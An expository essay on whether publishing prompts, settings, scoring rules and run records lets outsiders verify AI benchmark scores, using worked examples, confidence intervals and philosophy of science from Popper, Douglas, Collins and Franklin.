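# Whether detailed reporting lets outsiders verify AI evaluation results

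## How a benchmark score is produced and reported

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for grading the responses, used to measure what an AI system can do. Developers run each new model on many benchmarks and publish the results, mostly as percentages. Companies use these scores to choose products, regulators use them to weigh risks, and researchers use them to track progress, but hardly any of these readers can check a score before relying on it. The usual proposal is for developers to publish more detail, such as the settings, the software, and perhaps every answer the model gave. That detail might let outsiders test and confirm a result, or it might only give them a more exact claim to take on trust, depending on what goes into the score.

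### From a model to a grade

Epoch AI, a research group that tests models built by others, used the benchmark GPQA-Diamond to show how many decisions even a simple test involves. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Evaluators call each question or task in a benchmark an item.

The evaluator first has to decide exactly which model to test, and a product name is often too vague. Anthropic, for instance, offers one set of trained weights (the numbers that make up a model) in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers. Each section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair identifies the configuration tested. If a model's weights are downloadable, the evaluator may also have to choose a host, because several companies may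 run the same model on their own servers. Epoch AI got different GPQA-Diamond scores for the same model depending on which company hosted it.

The set of items tested may be smaller than the benchmark's name implies. When OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because it had trouble with the computing infrastructure.

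The evaluator puts each item in a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, and chooses the sampling settings, which govern how the model picks its words. A language model writes one fragment of text (a token) at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. The temperature setting controls how readily it picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, reports that repeated runs differ even at temperature 0, because of effects such as how a provider batches requests. Many current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found four different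 prompts, two of which tell the model to think step by step, and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0.

A model that has to repair a program or search the web needs more setup than one answering multiple-choice questions. It also needs a harness, the software around the model during a test, which many researchers call a "scaffold". In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the harness consists of prompts, tools, interfaces, control logic, memory and retries. A harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed actions may let it finish a long task that it would never finish in a simpler harness. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 15% for one model on SWE-bench Verified.

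The evaluator also sets a budget, which is a limit on tokens, turns, attempts, time or money. An attempt ends when it reaches the limit, even if the task is unfinished. OpenAI therefore advises that if results are still improving as the budget grows, evaluators should present the score as performance under that budget, not as the most the model can do.

A grader then marks each response right or wrong. For GPQA-Diamond, the grader is normally a short script that searches the response for a letter from A to D, so a correct answer in an unexpected format may be marked wrong. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against a test suite. On SWE-bench Verified, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. Evaluators often use a second language model to grade free-text answers, and sometimes use people. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for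 AI agents* explains that code graders are fast and repeatable but brittle, that model graders can handle open-ended answers but may grade the same answer differently each time, and that human experts are expensive but set the standard for the other two.

Because a model's responses vary, a careful evaluator runs each item several times, and each attempt is called a trial. Epoch AI gives 8 to 32 runs as usual for a benchmark of this kind, but to save money it averaged four per model in its comparison of server companies. When a server error kept a trial from producing an answer in that comparison, Epoch AI retried up to three times and then marked the item wrong, since unreliable service was part of what it wanted to measure. For the scores on its public website, it normally clears the errors before reporting anything. Both policies are sensible, but they can yield different scores for the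 same model.

### A hundred answers, one number

In an invented example, a model attempts each of a benchmark's 20 questions five times, producing 100 answers. It gets eight questions right on all five trials, six on three trials, two on one trial, and four on none, for a total of 40 + 18 + 2 = 60 correct answers. Four of the 40 failures are blanks caused by server errors. For the last step, the evaluator needs a scoring rule, a procedure for turning these outcomes into the figure it will report.

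| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers among all answers | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Correct answers, leaving out the four blanks | 60 of 96 | 62.5% |
| Questions with at least one correct answer in five | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Questions with a majority of correct answers | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Questions with five correct answers in five | 8 of 20 | 40% |

Every row comes from the same 100 answers. The 80% and 40% figures are known as pass@k and pass^k, where *k* is the number of trials. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k equals *p*^*k*. For *p* = 0.75 and three trials, these are 98% and 42%, and the gap widens with more trials. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a programming assistant whose suggestions the user can test, and pass^k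 for products that customers expect to work every time. A mean over all trials estimates typical performance. None of these is the true score, so a percentage is ambiguous unless its scoring rule is reported too.

Suppose the developer publishes "60%". A reader can no longer recover:

- which questions the model missed, and whether they cluster in one subject;
- how steady it was (a second model that always solves 12 questions and never solves the other eight also scores 60%, and does so under every rule in the table that counts the blanks);
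- whether a failure was a wrong answer, a refusal, a server error or an attempt that ran out of budget;
- what the model wrote and how the grader read it;
- the prompt, the temperature, the harness and the number of trials;
- how far chance could have moved the result.

Chance affects benchmark scores more than published tables tend to suggest. If we treat GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one model, got averages between 74% and 80%, and could not distinguish the differences from chance.

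Even the full set of answers may not reveal contamination, the evaluators' term for test items, their answers or close variants reaching the model in training or during the test. For example, a model with web access might find the answer key online. The score then partly reflects memory or search, although the benchmark's name suggests that it measures reasoning or knowledge. Suppose that two of the eight questions the model always gets right appeared with their answers on a web page in its training data. Without those two, the score would be 50 of 90, or about 56%.

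Scoring rules also affect real results. When Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the model often refused tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, so Vals AI let two other Claude models step in as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks: 85.02% with the fallbacks' help, and 79.03% if every task that needed help counts as a failure. The fallbacks took part in 23 of the 267 tasks, and the scores imply that 16 of those succeeded. On SRE Bench, the fallbacks took part in 195 of 262 tasks, and the score drops from 22.90% to 10.69% when those tasks count as failures. Vals AI published both figures, but a ranking with one score column can show only one of them.

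Rankings often go further and average several benchmarks into one score. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model reached the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026 with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. The index combines nine evaluations, and the Claude entry was labeled "max with fallback", so the one-point difference depends on many choices about settings and counting.

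### Who publishes scores, and where

Developers publish most of their own results in a system card or model card, the document that accompanies a new model, and repeat the best of them in company posts. An evaluation by the model's developer is called first-party, and one by anyone else is called third-party. *FLARE-AI* (2026) classes a contracted tester as a second party, between the two, because an outside firm that the developer pays and gives access to is less independent than one that buys access like any other customer.

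The first-party or third-party label applies to each result, not to the whole document. Anthropic ran the majority of the evaluations in its September 2026 card in-house, and it generally took the figures for rival models from those rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards. One comparison table can therefore contain numbers from several testers using different harnesses. Some developers also test competitors' models themselves. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) classified 20 of 248 post-release sources as mixed, with first-party results for the provider's own model and third-party results for everyone else's.

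Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and Vals AI publish results on their own websites, and academic groups publish in papers, often the same papers that introduce a benchmark. Leaderboards collect scores for many models on one page, some from tests their operators run and others copied from elsewhere. Government institutes are a smaller group of evaluators. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called CAISSI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tests models before and after release.

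These publishers share no common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) set out to gather public results into one database and found 31 formats across more than 2,000 benchmarks. The database has a field for the tester's relationship to the developer, because the incentives behind a result and how easily it can be reproduced can depend on who ran the test.

### The three layers of a report

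An evaluation report here means any published account of an evaluation, from a paper to one line on a leaderboard. It can contain up to three layers: the score, a description of the method, and the records of the runs.

A score by itself consists of a model's name, a benchmark's name and a number. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". That figure is the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500, one of several versions of a mathematics benchmark. Another evaluator could publish a different number for "GPT-5 on MATH" without either of them having made a mistake.

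Readers need a description of the method to know how a score was produced. OpenAI recommends that, where security and confidentiality allow, evaluators state the claim they are testing, the kind of tasks, the exact model with its settings, tools and harness, the budget, and the checks they made for problems such as contamination. A full description would also include the scoring rule and the exact prompts, but few published reports are that complete.

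Run records, which many evaluators call logs or transcripts, are the saved inputs, outputs, actions and errors of each trial. Anyone with these records can derive the item-level results, meaning the outcome on each question. NAAIMES considers a mean score insufficient by itself and tells evaluators to keep the records of both the model under test and any second model that graded it, which is a weaker requirement than publishing them. Batzner and colleagues' database requires a file for the overall score but lets contributors leave out the companion file for item-level data.

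Run records are of limited use without a description of the evaluation. NAAIMES warns that logs may become uninterpretable unless the evaluator also notes the model version, the provider, the code version and the settings. A description without records is only the reporter's statement, which can be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because it had described a change in the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark that was not yet in place for the runs behind the published scores. The card described the grading precisely, but its readers could not tell that the description didn't match those runs. Someone with the saved outputs could have regraded them under the rule in the card and compared the totals.

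An outside party is a person or organization that neither built the model nor produced the result. Given only a score, it can believe the score, doubt it, or run its own test, which may differ from the developer's in many unknown ways. The question is what more it can do when the developer adds a description of the method, and then the run records.

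## What it means for a result to be verifiable by others

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientific statements are objective in the sense that different people can test them, which he called inter-subjective testing. He started from Immanuel Kant, who had called a justification objective if anybody could in principle test and understand it. Popper based objectivity on testing alone because he thought scientists could keep testing a theory but never fully justify it, since a theory that has passed every test so far may still fail the next.

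A scientist's confidence in a result does not make it verifiable by others. Popper wrote that he could be so convinced of a statement that every doubt seemed absurd, and this would give nobody else the slightest reason to accept it. Likewise, a developer's confidence in its own benchmark score gives outsiders no reason to accept the score. Popper also thought that no serious physicist would publish an "occult" effect, meaning one they could not tell others how to reproduce. Instructions for reproducing a result are therefore a minimum requirement, which is part of the case for detailed evaluation reports.

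In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper traces scientific objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation" of many scientists, and gives little credit to any one scientist's efforts to be fair (passage reproduced in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity*). This co-operation needs free criticism and an arbiter that all sides accept. For Popper, that arbiter was public experience, which anyone who takes the trouble can repeat.

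In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper asks only that people be able to test a statement, whether or not anyone has yet done so. Every test relies on further statements, such as that the thermometer worked or that the grader read the answer correctly, and people could go on testing those forever. Popper has them stop at statements that the investigators are likely to agree on. If the investigators disagree, they continue testing or start again. If they still can't agree, the statements may never have been inter-subjectively testable.

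This suggests that a reported evaluation result is intersubjectively verifiable for a group of people if each of them can put it to a test that it might fail, reach the same verdict as the others, and defend that verdict with evidence the others can examine, without having to take the reporter's word. A result can be verifiable in this sense without being provable or even true. If a false score is verifiable, the people who test it will agree that it is false.

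A percentage also usually stands for several claims. For the 60% in the invented benchmark, the developer is claiming that 60 of 100 answers in one particular run were correct under some scoring rule. Readers will assume that the same model in the same setup would score about 60% again. Most of them care about the broader question of how good the model is at this kind of work. Outsiders may be able to test one of these claims but not the others.

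### Other meanings of "objective"

People often defend a score by calling it objective, which can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* starts with faithfulness to the facts, meaning that a claim is objective if it correctly describes the world. A developer's score can be objective in this sense even if nobody outside the company can check it.

Another meaning is freedom from personal bias, which scientists pursue with measurement and fixed rules. The encyclopedia discusses the historian Theodore Porter, who called quantification a technology of distrust because officials whose judgment others won't accept turn to public, rule-bound numbers. Benchmarks appeal to people partly for this reason, since a customer who distrusts a salesperson may still accept a percentage. But a script can grade answers without personal bias and still produce a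 score that no outsider can test.

The encyclopedia also treats objectivity as a feature of scientific communities, on the view that even the most careful researchers cannot achieve it alone. This is the meaning closest to Popper's, and it contains some distinctions that matter for benchmarks. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, counts eight senses of the word, three of which concern how groups reach agreement:

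- *Procedural objectivity*: the same outcome results whoever carries out the procedure. Douglas's example, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, fits GPQA-Diamond.
- *Concordant objectivity*: competent observers, asked separately, give the same judgment.
- *Interactive objectivity*: people argue with one another until they find out why they disagree. This is the reason scientists share data and open their models to examination.

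Douglas argues that none of these reduces to another, and each has its own weakness. A fixed procedure removes the grader's judgment but still depends on the judgment of whoever designed it. For example, the rule that a server error counts as a wrong answer gives the same result whoever applies it, but someone had to choose that rule. Observers who agree may share an illusion. Discussion works better with varied participants, but it also needs shared standards and some competence, and requiring more competence tends to make the group more alike.

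Intersubjective verifiability, as defined above, is closest to interactive objectivity, because each person must be able to defend a verdict with evidence the others can inspect. Ten people giving the same answer in a poll would show only concordant objectivity.

### Understanding, checking and agreeing

Discussions of transparency often conflate four states a reader can be in. She understands a claim when she knows what would make it true. She can check it when she has the means to find out whether it is true, and she has checked it when she has used those means. She agrees with it when she accepts it, for whatever reason.

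Understanding a result, accepting it and checking it are separate things. A customer can understand a system card well and accept every number in it without checking any of them. An engineer can download a test and run it to check a score with only a vague idea of what the questions measure. A rival laboratory can check a score and disagree with it. More detail in a report directly improves understanding. It may also persuade people, which is a reason for caution, because a reader can mistake the feeling of understanding a method for evidence that it worked.

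The ability to check a result is probably worth something even if nobody uses it, because a developer that knows its competitors can re-run a test has a reason to take care over it. That reason weakens if everyone assumes someone else has done the checking.

Whether a result can be checked also depends on who is checking, what means they have and how much effort it takes. Popper allows for this when he speaks of everyone who has learned the technique and takes the trouble. In the 1660s, for example, air pumps were so expensive and hard to build that very few existed. Christiaan Huygens reported from Amsterdam that water stayed suspended in a glass jar inside his pump, but Robert Boyle and Robert Hooke couldn't produce the effect with theirs in England. Hooke succeeded in 1663, after Huygens came over and guided him in person.

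A GPQA-Diamond score is relatively easy to check, because four full runs take 792 short exchanges, which anyone with an account can send to a publicly available model. A SWE-bench Verified score is harder to check. Even OpenAI could not run every problem because of trouble with its infrastructure. Whether a result is verifiable therefore depends on who is trying to verify it. A government institute with early access to a model might be the only outsider able to check a result. A result can also stop being verifiable if the developer changes or withdraws the model.

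### Four kinds of check

An outside party can test a score in roughly four ways. The table orders them by strength, meaning how many possible errors a successful test rules out.

| Check | What the checker needs | If the results match | If they don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | The saved outputs, the answer key and the scoring rule | The reported figure follows from these outputs | The grading, the rule or the records differ from the report |
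| Re-running | The original code and items, and access to the model | The same setup gives about the same score again | Chance, a changed model or server, or a mistake in the original run |
| Re-implementing | A description, the items and access to the model | The score doesn't depend on some hidden feature of the original code | An incomplete description, a bug on either side, or a fragile result |
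| Using a different test | A new test of the same ability, and access to the model | The ability isn't confined to the original items | One of the tests measures something else, or the ability is narrower than it seemed |

Failures, by contrast, are easiest to interpret at the top of the table and hardest at the bottom, because the more the checker changes, the more possible causes a mismatch has.

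With *re-scoring*, a checker who has the 100 saved answers from the invented benchmark can count the correct ones in minutes. If a fixed script does the grading, any difference from the reported score comes from a mistake or an unreported choice. For instance, a count of 62.5% instead of 60% would suggest that somebody had left out the four blank answers. If a language model does the grading, a small difference may be due to chance. Even if the scores match, the outputs might come from a different model, or the developer might have run the test several times and saved the best run.

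*Re-running* an evaluation also has to allow for chance in the answers. Suppose the frequencies in the invented run were the model's true success rates, so that it gets six questions right three times in five, two questions one time in five, and the rest always or never. The variance of the number of correct answers is 5 × (6 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.16) = 8.8, so the standard deviation is about three answers, and about 95% of re-runs would land between 54% and 66%. A checker who gets 57% has reproduced the result, and one who gets 42% has found a real discrepancy. Reproducing the result makes it much less likely that the original came from a lucky run or a fabricated number, but does little to expose a bug, because the checker has copied the bug along with the code.

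*Re-implementing* comes closest to Popper's picture of someone following the published instructions. The new team writes its own code, so it will probably make different mistakes, and agreement is therefore stronger evidence for the result. Disagreement is harder to interpret. The encyclopedia's article on objectivity notes that a failed replication may mean that the original finding, the replication, or both are biased. It cites the philosopher John Norton's argument that how much a failed replication counts depends on the researchers' background assumptions. In an evaluation, one such assumption would be that the details missing from the report don't affect the score.

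*Using a different test* checks the broad claim about ability, and it is the only one of these checks that can help if the original questions were a poor measure. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued for this sort of evidence using the example of microscopes. Biologists see the same pattern of dense bodies in cells through microscopes that work on quite different physical principles, and it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. Douglas calls this convergent objectivity and requires that the methods be independent, with no shared source of error. She also observes that one person working alone can achieve it, so it differs from agreement in a group. A success here doesn't confirm the original number. A fresh set of repair tasks might show that the model is good at repairing programs even if the developer miscounted its score on the old set.

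### When the two sides blame each other's equipment

The sociologist Harry Collins studied what happens when checks fail and the two sides can't agree on why. He identified a problem he called the experimenters' regress, which Franklin (1999) sums up in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*: a correct outcome is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. If nobody yet knows the correct outcome, they can't use it to judge the apparatus, so they can't tell whether the apparatus's result is correct.

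Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments failed to find them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Collins denied that the six were legitimate replications. He also held that Weber's detector could not be calibrated in the standard way, because it was a new type of device looking for something nobody had yet observed. In his view, physicists settled the matter by negotiation, influenced by careers, social interests and the usefulness of a result for future work.

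Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher of science, replied that the physicists had good reasons. The encyclopedia's article, which takes his side, lists them. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They also analysed their data with Weber's preferred algorithm, in case their own algorithm was hiding the signal, and still found no signal. They fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, which Weber could not do with his. Weber had also admitted a programming error that created spurious coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. The physicists had no formula for weighing these reasons, but Franklin thinks their judgment was reasoned.

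Collins did not change his view, replying that "reasonableness" is a social category and doesn't come from physics. A Cardiff University page on his papers describes the original negative results as essentially ambivalent, since a null result could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter was unskilled. On this account, the dispute ended around 1975, after one critic, Richard Garwin, published an unambivalent rejection and others followed, though it never ended for Weber and his supporters. Another Cardiff University page adds that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the electrostatic pulses used for calibration as a fair stand-in for gravitational waves. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) attributes to Franklin the view that calibration lets physicists validate how they produced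 a result independently of how they interpret it.

The same circular reasoning can appear in a dispute over a score, with each side judging the other's equipment by whether it produces the score that side thinks is right. Suppose a developer reports 60%, and an outside team re-implements the test and gets 42%. The developer says the team's harness is poor and cuts the model off too early, and its evidence is that a decent harness gets about 60%. The team says the developer's grader is too lenient, and its evidence is that strict grading gives 42%.

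Franklin's strategies give them something better to do:

- They can exchange outputs and grade each other's. If both graders give the developer's outputs 60% and the team's outputs 42%, then the graders agree and the difference lies in how each side ran the model.
- They can calibrate the graders with planted answers, some known to be right and some known to be wrong. This is the equivalent of the pulses of known energy.
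- They can calibrate the harnesses by running both on an older model whose score neither side disputes.
- They can remove a suspected cause, for example by raising the time limit in the team's harness, and see whether the gap closes.

The developer could still respond as Weber did and deny that an older model is a fair stand-in for the new one, which may use tools in ways the older one never did. That objection will sometimes be correct, and it is hardest to answer when someone claims that a model *cannot* do a task, because a critic can always suggest that a better harness would have revealed the ability. Claims that a model *can* do a task are easier to settle, because one recorded success is enough if others can examine it and rule out luck and leaked answers.

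On the whole, Franklin's reply seems to work better for benchmark scores than it did for gravitational waves. A harness is software, so the other side can have an exact copy of it, whereas nobody could have an exact copy of Weber's detector. But the physicists had each other's data and programs. If the developer shares only a description of its harness, the outside team can still plant answers in its own grader and change its own time limits, but it can't find out what the developer's grader would have done with the same outputs. The argument may well remain unresolved, as Collins would expect.

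### Three test cases

Suppose a report gives every prompt, every setting and the whole scoring rule, but the model is available only inside the company. Outsiders can understand the claim completely, but they can't test it. Popper's "occult" effects lacked instructions, whereas this result has excellent instructions that outsiders can't follow. The result is potentially verifiable, since the company could open access tomorrow, but until it does, outsiders have only the company's word. If the company also publishes the saved outputs, outsiders can re-score them and verify that they earn 60% under this rule. They still can't verify that this model wrote the outputs or that it would do as well again.

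Suppose the grader in the invented benchmark marks ten wrong answers as correct in every hundred questions, so that the model's real score is 50%. Ten teams independently re-run the test with this grader, and each gets a score near 60%. A single run has a standard deviation of about three points, so the average of ten has one of about 0.9, which makes it a precise estimate of the wrong number. The teams' agreement is procedural and concordant in Douglas's terms. It confirms that this procedure yields about 60%, but it does not support the claim that the model solves 60% of the questions.

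The broader claim is verifiable if the grader and the outputs are open, because any of the ten teams could read a sample of the graded answers and find the error, even though none of them did. If the grader is a closed service that the teams can't inspect, the definition has to exclude that case too, because independence from the reporter is worth little when the teams still have to trust the grader.

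Suppose a respected institute keeps its questions private to prevent contamination, tests a model and publishes only the score. Popper's view is fairly accommodating of this. Jarvie (2023), in *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, quotes him as saying that institutions can make public control possible even if it is "limited to a circle of specialists". Jarvie criticises Popper for equating control by specialists with control by the public, when scientific institutions are firmly closed to people without the expertise.

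The definition allows for both of them, because it treats a result as verifiable by particular people. If several bodies can each run the secret test and examine one another's work, the result is verifiable by those bodies. Everyone else has only their testimony, which may be very good. A single institute working alone is closer to another of Popper's cases that Jarvie discusses, a well-trained scientist stranded on an island like Robinson Crusoe. He can go on observing and theorising, but nobody is there to criticise him, and before long his work is little better than soothsaying. Popper called such work "revealed science". A larger staff helps somewhat, because colleagues catch each other's mistakes, but they share a director, a set of questions and a grader.

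Even when several institutions can check a result, they have to be free to disagree in public. Popper thought political power could damage such institutions by suppressing free criticism or failing to protect it, and a contract can have much the same effect. If it lets the developer veto publication, outsiders will hear about the tests that went well but can't know how many others were run.

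## Whether a finer description adds objectivity or only precision

A developer can answer doubts about a score by publishing more detail, such as another decimal place, the model's version number, the prompt or the time limit. This takes little effort and gives nobody new access to the model. A sceptic might reply that outsiders now have a more exact claim but no better way to test it. The dispute is easy to confuse because people use "precise", "accurate" and "objective" interchangeably to describe a detailed result, though a result can have any of these qualities without the others.

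### Precise words and precise measurements

A statement's descriptive precision is how many possibilities it rules out. "About 80%" rules out less than "83 of 100 questions". Even the exact count is consistent with more than six billion billion different sets of 17 missed questions. A developer that lists the missed questions rules out all but one of these sets.

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines measurement precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions. According to a note to the definition, it is an error to use the word to mean accuracy, which is how close a measured value is to the true value. Trueness is how close the average of infinitely many repeated measurements would be to a reference value. The lenient grader from the ten-team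 example, whose re-runs consistently give about 60% when the model's real score is 50%, has good precision and poor trueness.

The vocabulary also distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is agreement between results when the same people use the same procedure and equipment in the same place over a short time. Reproducibility is agreement between results from different people in different places with different measuring systems. AI researchers often use "reproducible" for both.

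Precision and accuracy don't depend on who can check a measurement. A company could measure an unreleased model precisely and accurately, but the score would still not be objective in Popper's sense, because nobody else could test it.

A finer description narrows one kind of uncertainty. According to a note in the vocabulary, the definition of a quantity never contains every detail, so more than one true value fits it. "The model's score on this benchmark" is a loose definition in this sense. In the invented benchmark, a developer that names its scoring rule reduces the five possible scores to one. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales that researchers choose. If so, anyone who reports a capability has to describe the operations to make clear what the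 number refers to. But the description doesn't bring the estimate closer to the true value of that quantity.

### 83 against 87

The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* uses the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. (AAIMES Network and NAAIMES are two abbreviations for the same group of government institutes.) It gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for this score, which is roughly the range of success rates on similar questions that would fit the result. These figures match the Wilson interval:

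[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the fraction of correct answers, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For *p* = 0.83 and *n* = 100, the part in square brackets is 0.849 ± 0.076 and the divisor is 1.038, so the Wilson interval is about 74% to 89%. Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 76% to 90% but works badly for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets none of five questions right, the simpler formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%.

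Suppose a second model gets 87 of the 100 questions right, which gives an interval of 79% to 92%. The AAIMES Network warns that when intervals overlap like this, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. But overlap is only a rough test. Ayyagari (2026) points out in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a study of AI graders, that two models given the same test tend to do well on the same items, so comparing their separate intervals produces too many ties. Comparing the models question by question is better.

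Even question-by-question results can't show whether a model that scores 87 out of 100 is better than one that scores 83. In the case most favourable to the higher-scoring model, it answers correctly every question the other did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, all four of those differences would favour the same model one time in eight. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or less. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the evaluator would need about 610 questions before a four-point lead exceeded its margin of error.

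The prompt, temperature, harness and model version aren't in the formula for the confidence interval, so publishing them doesn't narrow it. Neither does writing 83.00% instead of 83%. Using more questions does, and 830 correct answers out of 1,000 give an interval of 81% to 85%. Reporting the number of questions doesn't make the result more certain, but it lets readers calculate how uncertain the result is. The interval covers only chance variation in which questions are in the benchmark, so a lenient grader could add ten points to the score and barely change the interval's width.

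### The sceptical argument

The arithmetic is about how much a number tells us. The sceptic's argument is about who can test it:

1. A result is objective to the degree that others can test it.
2. A finer description makes the claim more specific.
3. Being told more gives nobody the means to test what they are told.
4. So a finer description alone adds precision and not objectivity.

If this argument is right, a developer could write a hundred pages about its methods and leave outsiders no better able to verify its results than if it had published a single percentage. That is awkward for anyone campaigning for longer system cards. The conclusion follows from the premises, but all three are open to objection.

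### Whether objectivity is only testability

In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), the statisticians Gelman and Hennig would replace the word "objectivity" with four qualities: transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. Transparency includes clear definitions and full communication of reasoning, procedures and limitations. On this view, a developer that describes its evaluation more fully makes it more objective in one respect, even before anyone tests the results.

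In one of Gelman and Hennig's examples, Hennig and a colleague sorted people into groups using American survey data on income, savings and other features. They thought the ratio between two people's savings mattered more than the difference, so they took logarithms. Many people had no savings, and zero has no logarithm, so they first had to add a constant to every amount. With a constant of 1, the method keeps everyone without savings strictly apart from everyone else, while with 200 it treats a person with nothing as quite similar to a person with $100. Gelman and Hennig don't believe the constant has a true value. Hennig and his colleague disclosed the problem and tested how much the choice mattered, so their readers know that the groups depend partly on a decision, which they couldn't have known from the final groups alone. A benchmark's rule for counting server errors is the same sort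 of decision.

The sceptic can answer from the same paper, in which Gelman and Hennig write that "transparency is not enough" and, under correspondence to observable reality, list clear conditions for reproduction, testing and falsification. Their discussion of opinion polls shows that a method can have some of these qualities without the others. Pollsters have long treated random sampling as the gold standard, and outsiders can easily see how it works. But about 90% of the people American telephone pollsters call don't respond, so the pollsters are in effect working with volunteers. The method does well on transparency and consensus and less well on the other two. Similarly, a developer might openly report the best of ten runs. Readers could then discount the score, but it would still be biased.

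The list is also open to dispute. In a published reply, *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, the statistician Robert (2017) doubted that the new terms would make things clearer for everyday users and did not see consensus as a necessary virtue.

The sceptic would probably do best to speak of verifiability instead of objectivity. The first premise is then true by definition, and the conclusion becomes that description alone makes a result more precise and more transparent, but no more verifiable. This is weaker than the original claim that detail adds only precision, but if it is true, detailed reports alone still don't provide the verifiability that most people want from them.

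### Details that others can follow

A finer description makes a claim more specific, and some details also let an outsider repeat the work. "The model scored 83.00%" is only an assertion. "We sent each question with this prompt at temperature 0, and graded the answers with this script" is also an assertion, but a stranger could follow it to do the same thing. The AAIMES Network asks for such details, including the code or equation for a metric, the prompt and version of any second model used as a grader, and the written instructions given to human graders. Nobody could repeat a review from the sentence "Experts carefully reviewed the answers", but they could try if they had the experts' marking criteria.

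A sceptic could reply that instructions don't prove the developer followed them. Anthropic's description of its BenchCAD grading was precise, but it didn't match the runs behind the published scores. This matters to readers who want to know what happened in those runs. Most readers care more about whether the same model in the same setup would score about 83% again, and an outsider can test that directly by following the instructions.

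The other reply is that outsiders can't use the instructions without the questions and the model. This reply succeeds when the model is unreleased, but fails when the benchmark is public and anyone can buy access to the model. The second premise is therefore true but incomplete, because a sentence can both make a claim more specific and tell others how to test it.

### Testing a claim by reading it

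Popper would say that people who learn more about a claim are better placed to test it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he compares the claim that all closed orbits of heavenly bodies are circles with the claim that they are all ellipses. Every circle is an ellipse, so the first claim is more precise and rules out more, and any observation that refutes the second also refutes the first. Popper holds that ruling out more makes a claim more testable and more informative about the world. Similarly, a reported result of "83 of 100, with these 17 missed" can be wrong in many more ways than "about 80%".

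Popper compares statements by which observations would contradict them, whoever is in a position to make those observations. A detailed claim about an unreleased model rules out a great deal, but outsiders can't check whether any of it happens. Popper also recognised a limit set by instruments. If two theories differ by less than anyone can measure, no experiment can decide between them until the measurements improve. Similarly, a test of a few hundred questions can't resolve the difference between a model that scores 83.2% and one that scores 83.4%, however specific those figures are.

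The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty, raised by the physicist Pierre Duhem. To test Newton's laws on the planets, astronomers must also make assumptions about the number of planets, their masses and how the atmosphere bends light. If a prediction fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong. A detailed report contains many such assumptions, so when an outsider gets 70% instead of the reported 83%, the developer can blame the server, a software library or a silent change to the model. On balance, though, detail seems to help the outsider, because the developer can't blame a condition that the outsider copied exactly but can keep blaming one that nobody wrote down.

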